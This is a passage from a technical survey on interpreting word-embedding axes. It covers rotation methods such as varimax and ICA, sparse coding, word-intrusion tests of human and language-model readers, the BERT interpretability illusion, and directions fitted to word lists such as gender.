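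Here $\lambda_{ij}$ is the position of word $i$ on axis $j$. The part weighted by $1-\kappa$ penalises words that lie far out on several axes, and the part weighted by $\kappa$ penalises axes on which many words lie far out. Quartimax sets $\kappa$ to 0, and varimax sets it to one divided by the number of words. With Park and colleagues' 306,491 words, the varimax value is about 0.000003, so the two methods give almost the same result. They can differ more on other data. In the simulations in *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* (2025), quartimax gave factors that were easier to interpret.

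Before rotation, the top words on a typical word2vec coordinate were *mining*, *footballer*, *population*, *laps* and *settled*. After rotation, the top words on one axis were *twitter*, *facebook*, *youtube*, *myspace* and *internet*, and those on another were *pennsylvania*, *ohio*, *maryland*, *philadelphia* and *illinois*. The rotation started from word2vec's raw coordinates, which are arbitrary, so the improvement looks larger than it would in a comparison with principal components.

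Rotation leaves every cosine between words unchanged as long as the axes stay at right angles, and Park and colleagues' scores on analogies and word similarity did not change. They also tried oblique rotations, which do not keep the axes at right angles and so change the cosines. With these, agreement with human similarity ratings rose from 0.374 to 0.422, while accuracy on grammatical analogies fell from 65 to 62 per cent.

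Unlike principal components, varimax axes don't come in decreasing order of variance, so none of them is "the" leading direction. They also depend on how many components are rotated. Rotating eight can give quite different axes from rotating fifty, whereas the third principal component is the same however many are kept.

### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) came from signal processing, where the standard problem is to recover individual voices from recordings of several people talking at once. ICA has three steps when applied to word vectors.

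1. Centre the vectors.
2. Whiten them. This means finding the principal components and rescaling each to a variance of 1. If $X$ holds the centred vectors, the result is $Z=XA$ with $Z^\top Z/n=I$.
3. Rotate the whitened vectors, $S=ZR$, so that the distribution of words along each axis is as far from a bell curve as possible.

After whitening, the vectors vary equally in all directions, so PCA has nothing left to work with. The last step relies on the central limit theorem, by which sums of independent quantities look more Gaussian than the quantities themselves. An axis that blends several concepts should therefore look more like a bell curve than one that follows a single concept. FastICA, the usual program, measures the departure from a bell curve as

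$$\bigl(\mathbb{E}[G(s)]-\mathbb{E}[G(\nu)]\bigr)^2,\qquad G(x)=\log\cosh x$$

where $s$ is a word's position along the axis and $\nu$ is a Gaussian variable. With fourth powers in place of $\log\cosh$, the procedure is nearly varimax on whitened data.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied ICA to 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on 17 million words of English. They named each axis after its top word. *Ferrari* has large values on the axes for cars and for Italian things, and *kurosawa* on those for film and for Japanese things. When they set all but each word's few largest coordinates to zero, ICA preserved performance on analogies and word similarity better on average than PCA or varimax did. ICA also did better on an automatic version of the word intrusion test, which the next section covers.

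They also checked whether the axes encoded word frequency, the main rival explanation for the leading principal components. The first few PCA axes again encoded frequency, but the ICA axes showed no marked frequency bias. Both sets of axes describe the same points, so the frequency information is still present, but ICA spreads it over many axes.

However, whitening gives the three-hundredth principal component the same weight as the first, so an ICA of all 300 dimensions no longer analyzes the leading subspace, and its axes have no natural order. Yamagiwa and colleagues sort them by skewness, or lopsidedness. Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, count the missing order as an advantage, because a word then becomes a set of equally important features. But it is a drawback for anyone asking which concepts account for most of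 the variation among words. One remedy is to keep only the leading principal components before whitening.

The number of components also affects whether ICA works at all. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, applied ICA to embeddings from 25 current models that turn whole texts into vectors. ICA worked with 32 components, but with many more it failed to converge or gave no clear signal, which they attributed to small and uniform datasets. In one multilingual model, a single component accounted for most of the difference between English sentences and their French translations, so that component encodes which language a sentence is in. No component stood out like this in a model that scored lower on matching translations.

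### The same axes in other languages and models

Yamagiwa and colleagues found that ICA produces similar axes in embeddings trained separately. They took fastText vectors for 50,000 words in each of seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, and ran ICA on each language alone. They then paired the axes whose values correlated most strongly across dictionary translations. Axes for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals appeared in all seven languages. Principal components matched much less well, as one would expect if near-ties in variance rotate them differently in each language.

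The same procedure matched fastText axes with those of BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence, and with those of five image models. One image model had been trained to match pictures with text, so its agreement with word vectors is less surprising, but two others without that training also aligned well. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) reports more than 100 axes that recur across GloVe, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia.

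A translation test shows more clearly how close the match is. Yamagiwa and colleagues used the paired axes to find the nearest foreign word to each English one, and the result was a correct translation 19.5 per cent of the time, averaged over five European languages. The figure was 0.9 per cent with PCA and 84.7 per cent with a linear map fitted directly to translation pairs, so the ICA axes capture some broad structure that the languages share but miss much of the detail. The word "universal" in the paper's title also overstates the agreement because the heat maps show only the 100 best-matched axes out of 300.

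Unlike principal components, independent components don't depend on how the axes of the word vectors are stretched, because whitening cancels the stretching. In the same test, Yamagiwa and colleagues distorted each language's vectors with a random rotation and stretching. Accuracy for a map restricted to rotations and reflections fell from 85.0 to 18.7 per cent, while ICA's fell only from 19.5 to 18.6.

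### Stability across runs

PCA gives the same components every time on the same vectors, apart from their signs, but FastICA starts from a random rotation and can give different components on each run. Musil and Mareček ran FastICA twice on one set of word2vec vectors and found that a large share of the components in one run correlated strongly with exactly one component in the other.

Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, measured this more carefully. They ran ICA ten times on 300-dimensional fastText vectors for each of three languages and grouped the resulting components into 300 clusters. They scored each cluster with a quality index, which is near 1 when the cluster's members closely resemble one another and differ from components in other clusters. The index exceeded 0.8 for 118 clusters in English, 104 in Chinese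 and 64 in Japanese. Between a fifth and two-fifths of the axes were therefore highly reproducible, depending on the language, and a name given to any of the others may describe only one run.

Li and colleagues then used significance tests to match axes across the languages, taking the 118 best from each. They found 47 groups, 26 of which included all three languages, with themes such as fishing, religion, film, mathematics and armies. About a third of the axes matched an axis in another language, which supports Yamagiwa and colleagues' claim of shared structure, but only for a minority of axes. Five people fluent in all three languages judged whether the matched axes were similar enough, and agreed with one another only moderately better than chance (a kappa of 0.364, where 1 is perfect agreement).

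### One meaningful pole

Principal components often have a theme at each end, such as purposeful action at one and people who are looked at on the other. Independent components usually have a theme at only one end. Musil and Mareček showed this with 512-dimensional word2vec vectors trained mostly on news. They assigned each word to the component on which it had its largest absolute value, and called a component one-sided if more than 70 per cent of its words lay at the same end. About 361 components were one-sided, and about 161 had words spread more evenly between the two ends. These approximate counts add up to slightly more than 512.

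Musil and Mareček suspect that most of the spread-out components contain noise. The one-sided components include ones for years, percentages, basketball scores and the surnames of famous people called David, as well as separate ones for different sports. These categories reflect the topics of the news more than the basic building blocks of meaning.

Park and colleagues' varimax-style rotations show a similar pattern, in that axes with more coherent words at one end tend to have less coherent words at the other. The correlations were between −0.43 and −0.73 for the three orthogonal rotations that gave the most coherent axes. This makes sense if an axis represents the presence of a feature. Words about warfare share a topic, while all that the other words share is not being about warfare. In the six-word example, the rotation replaces "military versus music" with "military or not" and "musical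 or not".

### Multiplying components

One-sided features are easy to combine. Musil and Mareček first flip each component so that its meaningful end is positive, then multiply two components and list the words with the highest product. In vectors trained on English fiction, one component has sound words at the top (*rumble*, *booming*, *roar*) and another has animals (*cats*, *predators*, *rats*). The words with the highest products are *growl*, *barking*, *purr*, *growls* and *whine*.

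Multiplying the values of two features works better here than adding them because a word then needs both features to score well. A word with values of 9 and 0 scores higher than one with 4 and 4 if the values are added (9 against 8), but lower if they are multiplied (0 against 16). Multiplying the sound and doors features gives *click*, *clang* and *creak*, and multiplying clothing and army gives *fatigues*, *uniforms* and *regimental*. Musil and Mareček picked these examples by hand, so the examples show that the method can work but not how often it does.

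Products of coordinates also help explain why two words are similar, because the cosine between two unit-length vectors is the sum of these products over all axes. In the 2024 work on cosine similarity, Yamagiwa and colleagues found a cosine of 0.485 between *ultraviolet* and *light* in whitened GloVe vectors. The cosine is the same on PCA and ICA axes because the two differ only by a rotation. However, a single ICA axis about the spectrum contributes 0.296 of the 0.485, while the PCA axes make many small contributions, none of which explains the similarity.

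### Dependence between independent components

If sound and animals were truly independent features, a word's position on one would tell nothing about its position on the other. Real topics aren't like that, and ICA can only make its axes as independent as a rotation allows. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured what remains with

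$$\mathbb{E}(S_i^2S_j^2)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}S_{t,i}^2\,S_{t,j}^2$$

where $S_{t,i}$ is the position of word $t$ on axis $i$. Whitening makes the ordinary correlation between any two axes zero, but this quantity equals 1 only if the squares are uncorrelated too, as they would be under independence. It is higher when the same words tend to be extreme on both axes. For an axis about dishes and one about beer, it is 1.927. For dishes and an axis with *statesman*, *astronomer* and *philosopher*, it is 0.990.

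Oyama and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o mini which of two components was closer in meaning to a given one. It chose the most strongly dependent component in 69 per cent of comparisons and a weakly dependent one in 27 per cent. They also linked the components into a tree along the strongest dependencies. Neighbours in the tree include components about spacecraft, aircraft and ships. The words that contribute most to a link usually belong to both topics. For example, *ribose* and *deoxyribose* connect a component about DNA with one about acids.

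So the independence assumption behind ICA and Rohe and Zeng's guarantee for varimax is false for word embeddings. The axes are still readable, but the theorems don't show that they are the true factors. The axes are the best independent approximation to overlapping topics.

Another option is to model the relations between topics directly. In *Interpretable Topic Extraction and Word Embedding Learning using row-stochastic DEDICOM*, Hillebrand, Biesner and colleagues (2020) approximate a table of positive PMI values by $ARA^\top$. Each row of $A$ divides a word among a few topics, and $R$ records how strongly the topics are related to one another. They tried it on small artificial documents, each made of three Wikipedia articles. In one about soccer, bees and Johnny Depp, the method separated how soccer is played from how the sport is organised. We don't yet know whether it works on a large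 corpus.

### Sparse and non-negative coding

A rotation can't produce more axes than the vectors have dimensions. The centred example with three topics runs into this limit, because military, music and gardening point in three directions in a plane, which has only two perpendicular axes, so each topic can't have its own. Sparse coding allows many more axes than dimensions, provided that each word uses only a few of them.

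Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, minimise

$$\sum_i\Bigl(\|x_i-Da_i\|^2+\lambda\|a_i\|_1\Bigr)+\tau\|D\|^2$$

The columns of $D$ are the new axes, and $a_i$ lists how much of each axis to use when rebuilding word $i$'s original vector $x_i$. The term $\lambda\|a_i\|_1$ penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $a_i$, which makes most of them exactly zero. From 300-dimensional vectors, the method produced 3,000 axes, with more than 90 per cent of the entries zero.

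A variant also forbids negative entries, which imposes the one-sidedness that ICA produces without such a constraint. *SPINE* (2017), which uses a neural network for the same purpose, defends this by pointing out that people don't describe a place by saying it has no Statue of Liberty. In the three-topic plane, non-negative coding can give each topic its own axis, so each word needs only one non-zero number.

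The drawback is that the new vectors reconstruct the old ones only approximately, and distances between words change. The method also isn't guaranteed to have a single best solution, so different starting points can lead to different axes. On Faruqui and colleagues' benchmarks, the new vectors usually scored higher, with an average gain of 4.2 points.

Templeton (2021), in *Word Equations*, went further and used words as the axes. The method uses 3,000 common nouns, verbs and adjectives, adds 11 axes for grammatical properties such as tense, and writes every other word as a combination of them. For example, *carbon* is 0.79 *nitrogen* + 0.30 *fossil* + 0.13 *wood* + 0.11 *global*, plus smaller terms and grammatical ones. Every axis already has a label, so nobody has to infer its meaning from a list of words.

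The labels can still mislead. An axis called *shall* helped to predict favourable film reviews, which is puzzling from the label alone. The axis measures a formal, old-fashioned tone, as its top words *henceforth*, *herein* and *hereafter* show.

Accuracy also falls on some tasks. With about 20 non-zero entries per word, Templeton's vectors scored 20 per cent on a standard set of analogies, against 88 per cent for the original fastText vectors. Allowing about 127 entries raised this to 50 per cent, still below the 65 per cent that Faruqui and colleagues' learned axes reached with a similar number. But the vectors with 20 entries were slightly better than the originals for classifying film reviews, at 86.5 against 85.4 per cent. Analogies require picking out one exact word, so small errors in the rebuilt vectors reduce accuracy far more on analogies than on classifying whole reviews.

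## Testing the labels on human readers

A name that a researcher reads off a word list, such as Karkada and colleagues' "government" or "geography", is weak evidence that a component represents a concept, because a researcher can find a name for almost any list. The researcher sees all the words before choosing a theme, and can pick one that covers most of them and overlook the rest. Each component also has two poles, which gives the researcher two lists to choose from, and the name tends to come from the better one.

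People also see themes where there are none. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) included sets of ten randomly chosen sentences among those they showed annotators. At least one of two annotators reported a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets.

### The word intrusion test

In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether the output of topic models makes sense to people. A topic model is a program that finds topics in a collection of documents and gives every word a probability in each topic. Their test has a right answer that the person taking it doesn't know.

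The reader sees six words in random order and picks the one that doesn't belong. Five are the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, is chosen at random from words that are improbable in that topic but probable in another. It has to be probable in another topic because otherwise it would often be a rare word, and readers could spot it for that reason alone. Most people pick *apple* from *dog*, *cat*, *horse*, *apple*, *pig* and *cow*, but they can only guess when the words are *car*, *teacher*, *platypus*, *agile*, *blue* and *Zaire*.

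A topic's score is the share of readers who pick the intruder. Chang and colleagues hired eight online workers for each set of words. The workers did not have to name a theme, so they could not interpret a name loosely to make it fit the words.

A low score doesn't always mean the theme is missing. One topic from the *New York Times* had the top words *committee*, *legislation*, *proposal*, *republican* and *taxis*. Seven of the eight workers picked *taxis*, one of the topic's own words. They evidently recognised politics, but the topic still failed. The military component from Wikipedia, with *narrative* among its top words, could fail in the same way.

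Chang and colleagues also found that the models that best predicted unseen text often had the least coherent topics. Principal components are the directions that fit the data best, but a good fit likewise does not make them readable.

The rules of the test limit which themes it can detect. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns because early participants needed too much encyclopaedic knowledge to answer, and they told readers to judge meaning and ignore grammar. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024), which tested 19 master's students, also removed most names. Tests with these rules cannot cover the first Wikipedia component, which consists of personal names, or the noun and verb components that Musil found in Czech.

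For word embeddings, researchers usually show readers four top words from one pole of an axis and one intruder, so a reader who guesses at random picks the intruder 20 per cent of the time.

### Raw coordinates against independent components

Musil and Mareček ran the test on both poles of every axis of their 512-dimensional word2vec embedding, which made 1,024 tests. The intruder came from the top 10 per cent of words at a pole of another axis. Three annotators judged the raw word2vec coordinates and the ICA axes, but the principal components were tested only with the language model GPT-3.5.

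| Reader | Axes | Intruders found (of 1,024) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people (average) | word2vec coordinates | 317 | 31% |
| Three people (average) | ICA | 426 | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | principal components | 274 | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | word2vec coordinates | 292 | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | ICA | 467 | 46% |
| GPT-4 | word2vec coordinates | 273 | 27% |
| GPT-4 | ICA | 524 | 51% |

Every reader found more intruders on the ICA axes. GPT-4 found more than GPT-3.5 on the ICA axes but not on the raw coordinates, so the low score of the raw coordinates probably reflects the lists more than the reader's ability. The gap of 18 between principal components and raw coordinates is small, given that GPT-3.5's totals varied by about 12 from one set of test questions to another.

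The human answers also show a pattern like the one with *taxis*. On the ICA axes, all three annotators picked the intruder in 190 tests and the same wrong word in 82. On the raw coordinates, all three picked the intruder in only 90 tests and the same wrong word in 120. Random guessing would produce about 8 agreements on the intruder and about 33 on the same wrong word. (Musil and Mareček's table gives 8 for both, but there are four wrong words to agree on.) Many raw coordinates therefore had three top words that seemed to belong together and a fourth that did not.

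GPT-3.5 favoured words at certain positions in the question, so Musil and Mareček added a control. They asked each question five times, rotating the words so that the intruder appeared once in each position, and counted the intruder as found only if at least three of the five answers were right. A model that always picked the second word would be right once in five and would fail every test.

This rule also changes the chance rate. If the five answers were independent guesses, three or more would be right only about 6 per cent of the time. But a model may give the same word in all five versions, and if it picked that word at random, the rate would be 20 per cent again. The totals for people and models therefore can't be compared directly, though kinds of axes can still be compared within each reader's results.

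### Correcting for guesses

A score of 42 per cent includes lucky guesses. Suppose that readers always solve a share $p$ of the poles and guess on the rest. The share of intruders they find is then

$$f=p+0.2\,(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{f-0.2}{0.8}$$

For the ICA axes, $f$ is 0.42 and $p$ is about 27 per cent, or roughly 276 poles. For the raw coordinates, $f$ is 0.31 and $p$ is about 14 per cent, or roughly 140 poles. By this estimate, ICA doubles the number of readable poles, whereas the gain in the uncorrected scores is only a third.

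Most readable independent components have a theme at only one end. If all of them do, the 276 poles correspond to 276 readable components, a little over half of the 512.

These figures depend on the assumption that a pole is either clear to everyone or clear to nobody. If that were true, all three annotators should have agreed on the intruder for about 28 per cent of the ICA poles and 14 per cent of the raw ones, but they agreed for only 19 and 9 per cent. After a correction for chance agreement, all three really solved nearer 18 per cent of the ICA poles and 8 per cent of the raw ones. Many other poles were clear to one or two annotators, or left readers torn between two words. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* lets annotators record such hesitation, with one answer for an obvious intruder and another for a choice between two words.

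### The missing test of the leading components

Principal components had a slightly lower total than raw coordinates, which have no fixed meaning. The total covers all 512 components, whereas most of the readable examples that Karkada and colleagues found in Wikipedia and Hollis and Westbury found in news come from the first dozen or so. Musil and Mareček suggest that most of the later components contain only noise, so the lower total may not contradict those findings.

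A score for the whole embedding is very weak evidence of how readable its leading subspace is. The first 20 principal components account for only 40 of the 1,024 tests. Even if all 20 were perfectly readable at both ends, making them unreadable would lower the total only from 274 to 234.

None of these studies reports intrusion scores by the rank of the principal component. Musil and Mareček give only the total. Faruqui and colleagues came closest by testing the 25 coordinates with the highest variance in each of four embeddings. Three judges found the intruder 57 per cent of the time on average in the original embeddings, and 71 per cent after sparse coding. Correcting for guessing lowers these figures to about 46 and 64 per cent.

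The 57 per cent is well above the 31 per cent for all of Musil and Mareček's raw coordinates, as expected if high-variance directions are easier to interpret. But the two studies used different embeddings and judges. Two of Faruqui and colleagues' embeddings also had only about 50 dimensions, so the "top 25" was about half of them, and these 25 were coordinates rather than principal components. In one embedding, the top words on a high-variance coordinate were *due*, *positive*, *equal*, *focus*, *respect* and *better*, which have no obvious theme.

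So the intrusion results are not evidence for or against a name such as "government" for the second Wikipedia component. The missing experiment would take only 320 judgements if eight readers each judged both poles of twenty components.

### Scores computed without readers

Some researchers replace the reader with a formula. Yamagiwa and colleagues take the top five words of each axis and an intruder from the bottom half of the same axis. They then compute

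$$\mathrm{DistRatio}=\frac1d\sum_{a=1}^{d}\frac{\mathrm{InterDist}(a)}{\mathrm{IntraDist}(a)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of axes, InterDist is the average distance from the intruder to the top words, and IntraDist is the average distance among the top words. A ratio of 1 means the intruder is no further from the top words than they are from one another. Averaged over 300 axes, the ratio was 1.13 for PCA, 1.26 for varimax and 1.57 for ICA. It was 1.04 for a method that whitens the vectors but doesn't rotate them. Oyama and colleagues use the same ratio to grade individual ICA axes.

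The order agrees with the human preference for ICA over raw coordinates. However, the distances in the ratio come from the embedding under test. If *narrative* lies close to *combat* and *artillery* in the embedding, the list scores as coherent, even though a human reader would object. The ratio can show that an axis picks out a tight cluster, but not that people would find the cluster meaningful.

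The formula can also favour ICA regardless of what the words mean. In whitened vectors, the squared distance between two unrelated words averages 2 on each axis, or 598 over 299 axes. Suppose the top words on the remaining axis all have a value of 20, as they would if the axis marked a feature that one word in 400 has, and the intruder has a value of 0. The squared distance to the intruder is then 598 + 400 = 998, and the ratio is about √(998/598) = 1.29, even if the top words have nothing else in common. ICA searches for axes with extreme values like these, so some of its lead could come from how it chooses axes.

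Word categories compiled by people avoid the circularity. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) argues that intrusion tests are expensive and show only whether a dimension is interpretable, not how interpretable it is. It instead measures how much the words at the ends of a dimension overlap with ready-made categories, so a dimension can score well only if its theme is already on the list. *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (2018) also scores a randomly generated embedding to show what score to expect by chance. It adds an intrusion test, though with only five participants.

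### The interpretability illusion

The best-known warning about naming directions from their top examples concerns BERT, a 2018 language model. BERT turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, which researchers call neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the ten sentences in each of four text collections that had the highest value on a given neuron.

The sentences that activated neuron 221 most differed between collections. On a question-and-answer site, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had looked at only one collection would have confidently given the neuron a clear label. On average, a neuron had about 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

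The annotators also judged random directions and random sentences, without knowing which sets were random. The table shows how often both annotators found a pattern and how often only one did.

| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| the top of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| the top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| a random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

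Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction include several from one cluster, even if the direction represents nothing. The four collections occupy separate regions, so that cluster differs from one collection to the next. The annotators also contributed, because some found about three times as many patterns per list as others.

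Word embeddings also place similar words close together, so a readable list does not show that a direction is special there either. But Musil and Mareček's results are less discouraging. Raw word2vec coordinates are close to arbitrary directions, and readers solved only about 14 per cent of their poles after correcting for guessing, half as many as with ICA.

The difference may come from how strict the tests are. A pattern in the BERT study had to fit only three of the ten sentences, while in an intrusion test all four top words should fit. Almost every direction passes a loose test, so such a test can't distinguish good directions from arbitrary ones.

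Bolukbasi and colleagues found some directions with a stable meaning. They divided the sentences into five groups by their value on a neuron and counted how often each word appeared in each group. For about 2 per cent of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups in all four collections, far more often than expected by chance. Because this method uses the whole range of values along a direction, it can detect trends that the top ten examples alone could easily miss.

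Later work has tried to avoid the problem by using more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) takes its top examples from a large mixture of datasets, with each set drawn from at least two of them. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest values appeared only in one kind of text.

### Language models as judges

Language models make it practical to run intrusion tests on thousands of directions. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) checked whether the models' answers match those of people. They tested features from sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into many features, much as sparse coding does with word vectors. The reader, either a person or a model, sees five short passages with some words highlighted and tries to pick the one in which the feature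 is not active.

On 56 features, people found the intruder 65 per cent of the time. The model Claude Sonnet 3.5 mostly did well on the same features as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. It usually scored somewhat lower than people, so it doesn't seem to have relied on patterns that people can't see. A much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, found the intruder only 27 per cent of the time. The human readers were the authors, who are not typical readers.

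Paulo and Belrose also tried a score that requires less compute, which compares passages by their distances in a separate embedding model. Its correlation with human accuracy was only 0.48, which is another reason to doubt that distance formulas can replace human readers.

A judge can also succeed by noticing something trivial. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 intrusion tests on features from a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Claude was right in 34.3 per cent of 5,640 trials, while a simple rule that only compared which amino acids the examples highlighted was right 36.3 per cent of the time. Of the 17 features that passed with Claude, 16 also passed with the rule. Claude's success is therefore little evidence that it recognised anything deeper about the proteins.

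The first Wikipedia component has the same weakness. If a test put *jones*, *scott*, *gary* and *frank* beside *meters*, everyone would pick out *meters* because it is the only word that isn't a name. That result would support the labels "biography" and "English names" equally well. Jedryszek and Crook recommend intruders that share the top examples' easily spotted property. Here, the intruder would have to be another name, perhaps that of a city or a company.

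Small details of the set-up can determine the result. When Jedryszek and Crook limited the judge's answers to 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), it was right on 17 per cent of control questions with known answers, no better than guessing. With a limit of 512 tokens, it was right on 97 per cent. Without the control questions, they might have concluded that the features were unreadable.

Language models can also write the labels, but a label can be wrong even when the feature is coherent. Jedryszek and Crook asked the model to describe the 17 features that had passed and turned each description into a prediction about known proteins. The claims about amino acids were all correct, but the more specific claims about where in a protein the feature occurs held in only 11 of the 16 cases they could test. Some of the five failures may be due to too little data. An intrusion test would not have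 caught any of them, because it doesn't use the label.

### Controls for a sound test

Random directions are the most important control. The researcher draws them in the same embedding, lists their top words from the same vocabulary, and shows the lists to the same readers who see the leading components' lists. Lists of random words with similar frequencies show how often readers find a theme in words chosen by chance. Only the difference between readers' results on the components and on these controls is evidence that the components are interpretable.

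Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* that when a method extracts too many dimensions, the extra ones "may appear semantically coherent" even though they fit only noise. They choose the number of dimensions that best predicts similarities not used in fitting.

Labelling should be blind. The people who name the lists should see both poles of every direction, in random order, without knowing which lists are controls or what text the embedding comes from. Otherwise they may rely on their knowledge of the text, as seems to have happened with the "riverine" label for *Great Expectations*.

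Other readers can then test the labels. Templeton ran an intrusion test with and without the dimension's label as a hint, and the hint improved accuracy (p = 0.040). A label that doesn't describe the words should not improve accuracy.

The number of readers matters for judging whether a particular pole is readable. If three readers each guess among five words, at least two will pick the intruder in about 10 per cent of tests, which would be more than 100 of Musil and Mareček's 1,024. If eight readers guess, five or more will pick it in only about 1 per cent of tests.

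Testing a label on held-out words shows whether it predicts anything. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) applies this design to features of a neural network. One language model describes a feature from some examples, another uses the description to predict whether the feature will be active in new examples, and people do the same task for comparison.

A researcher could compute and name the components using half of the vocabulary, then show readers each label with pairs of words from the other half. If "government" is a good label for one end of a component, readers should be able to tell which word in each pair lies closer to that end. Some pairs should come from the middle of the component, because most words lie there and a top-ten list omits them.

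## Directions fitted to word lists and human ratings

Researchers can also choose a concept first, such as gender or concreteness, then collect words that represent it and compute the direction that best fits those words. This way, they don't have to guess a name for the direction from a list of top words. But the computation returns a direction whether or not the embedding contains the concept, so evidence that it does has to come from words not used in the fit.

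### Words from one category

The simplest starting point is a list of words from a category $C$, such as countries or religions. The category's direction is the one along which its vectors have the largest total squared projection:

$$u_1=\arg\max_{\|u\|=1}\ \sum_{w\in C}(u\cdot v_w)^2$$

This is the first direction of an SVD of the category's vectors. Unlike PCA, it doesn't subtract the average first, because the average is what the members have in common.

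In the Princeton bachelor's thesis *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, Lee (2015) tried this on 300-dimensional vectors for 60,265 words and names from Wikipedia. Lee split each category at random, computed the directions from one part and projected the held-out part onto them. In every category plotted, all the held-out words had positive projections on the first direction, and their projections on the second scattered around zero. Lee did the same with the differences between paired words, such as a country and its capital, and the only exceptions were one country-capital pair and one pair of a US city and its state.

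Lee concludes that the first direction holds what is general to a category and the later ones hold details of individual words. However, the scatter of words along the second direction follows largely from the geometry. The first direction lies close to the category's average and the second is at right angles to the first, so the words' positions along the second must average about zero.

The positive projections are also weaker evidence than they look, because all word vectors share a common part. In the six-word example, where military and musical words have an association of +0.4, the direction fitted to the military words gives each of them a projection of 1, but also gives each musical word a projection of 0.4. A list of random words would show how much of Lee's result comes from this common part. Subtraction cancels the common part for paired words, so the result for pairs is more convincing.

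Lee's search for new members is a better test of the categories because it compares members with everything else in the vocabulary. It uses ten directions per category and ranks words by how much of their vectors' length lies in the subspace those directions span. The top five for religion were *christianity*, *hinduism*, *taoism*, *buddhist* and *judaism*. Mistakes near the top of other lists included *london* as a tourist attraction and *aren* as a basketball player.

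The search for new pairs was less reliable. At the best settings, 91 per cent of the country-capital pairs it returned were correct, but only 51 per cent of the country-currency pairs were. It often matched African countries with the wrong currency, such as *kenya* with *franc*. Most of the countries paired with the franc in the data are African, so the fitted directions encoded "African country" as well as "currency of".

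### Differences between paired words

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used paired words to find a gender direction in the Google News vectors. They took ten pairs, including *she* and *he*, *mother* and *father*, and *Mary* and *John*, and computed the difference $d_i$ between the two vectors of each pair. The gender direction is the top component of these differences:

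$$g=\arg\max_{\|u\|=1}\ \sum_{i=1}^{10}(u\cdot d_i)^2$$

Subtracting the average of the ten differences first would be a mistake, because that average is mostly the gender contrast itself.

In the Google vectors, the first component holds most of the variance in the ten differences. It would hold all of it if the differences were parallel, and roughly a tenth if they were unrelated. The differences aren't exactly parallel, partly because words have other senses, as in "to man the station" or "to grandfather a regulation".

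For comparison, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran the same analysis on ten random directions, and the variance declined gradually from one component to the next. Random directions are a weak control, though, because real word vectors are not spread evenly. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) adds pairs of random words, and pairs that combine one gendered word with one random word. The half-gendered pairs also had a dominant first component, though it was less dominant than for pairs of two gendered words. A dominant component therefore doesn't prove that the direction represents gender. The half-gendered pairs may share only a contrast between words for people and other words.

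Comparisons with human judgments give more direct evidence. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as *waitress*, and words that are gendered by stereotype, such as *sewing*. A word's vector lay closer to the expected pronoun, *she* or *he*, for 92 per cent of the first list and 89 per cent of the second. The researchers also projected the names of occupations onto the difference between *she* and *he*. *Homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* were at the *she* end, and *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* at the *he* end. The occupations' positions correlated more strongly with their positions in a separate GloVe embedding (rank correlation 0.81) than with workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is (0.51).

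Semantic projection, which Grand, Blank and colleagues presented in 2022, extends the idea to scales such as size or danger. It places a word $w$ at

$$s(w)=v_w\cdot\frac{\bar a-\bar b}{\|\bar a-\bar b\|}$$

where $\bar a$ is the average vector of a few words for one end of the scale (*large*, *big*, *huge*) and $\bar b$ the average for the other end (*small*, *little*, *tiny*). Projecting the names of animals onto this line orders them by size, and one can then compare the order with people's ratings.

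### Labels and ratings

With a longer list of labelled words, researchers can fit the direction to the labels. DensRay, the method of Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, takes words with one of two labels, such as positive and negative. It looks for the direction along which words with different labels lie far apart and words with the same label lie close together. With $d_{vw}$ for the difference between the vectors of words $v$ and $w$, and $l$ for the label, it maximises $q^\top A\,q$ over directions $q$ of length one, where

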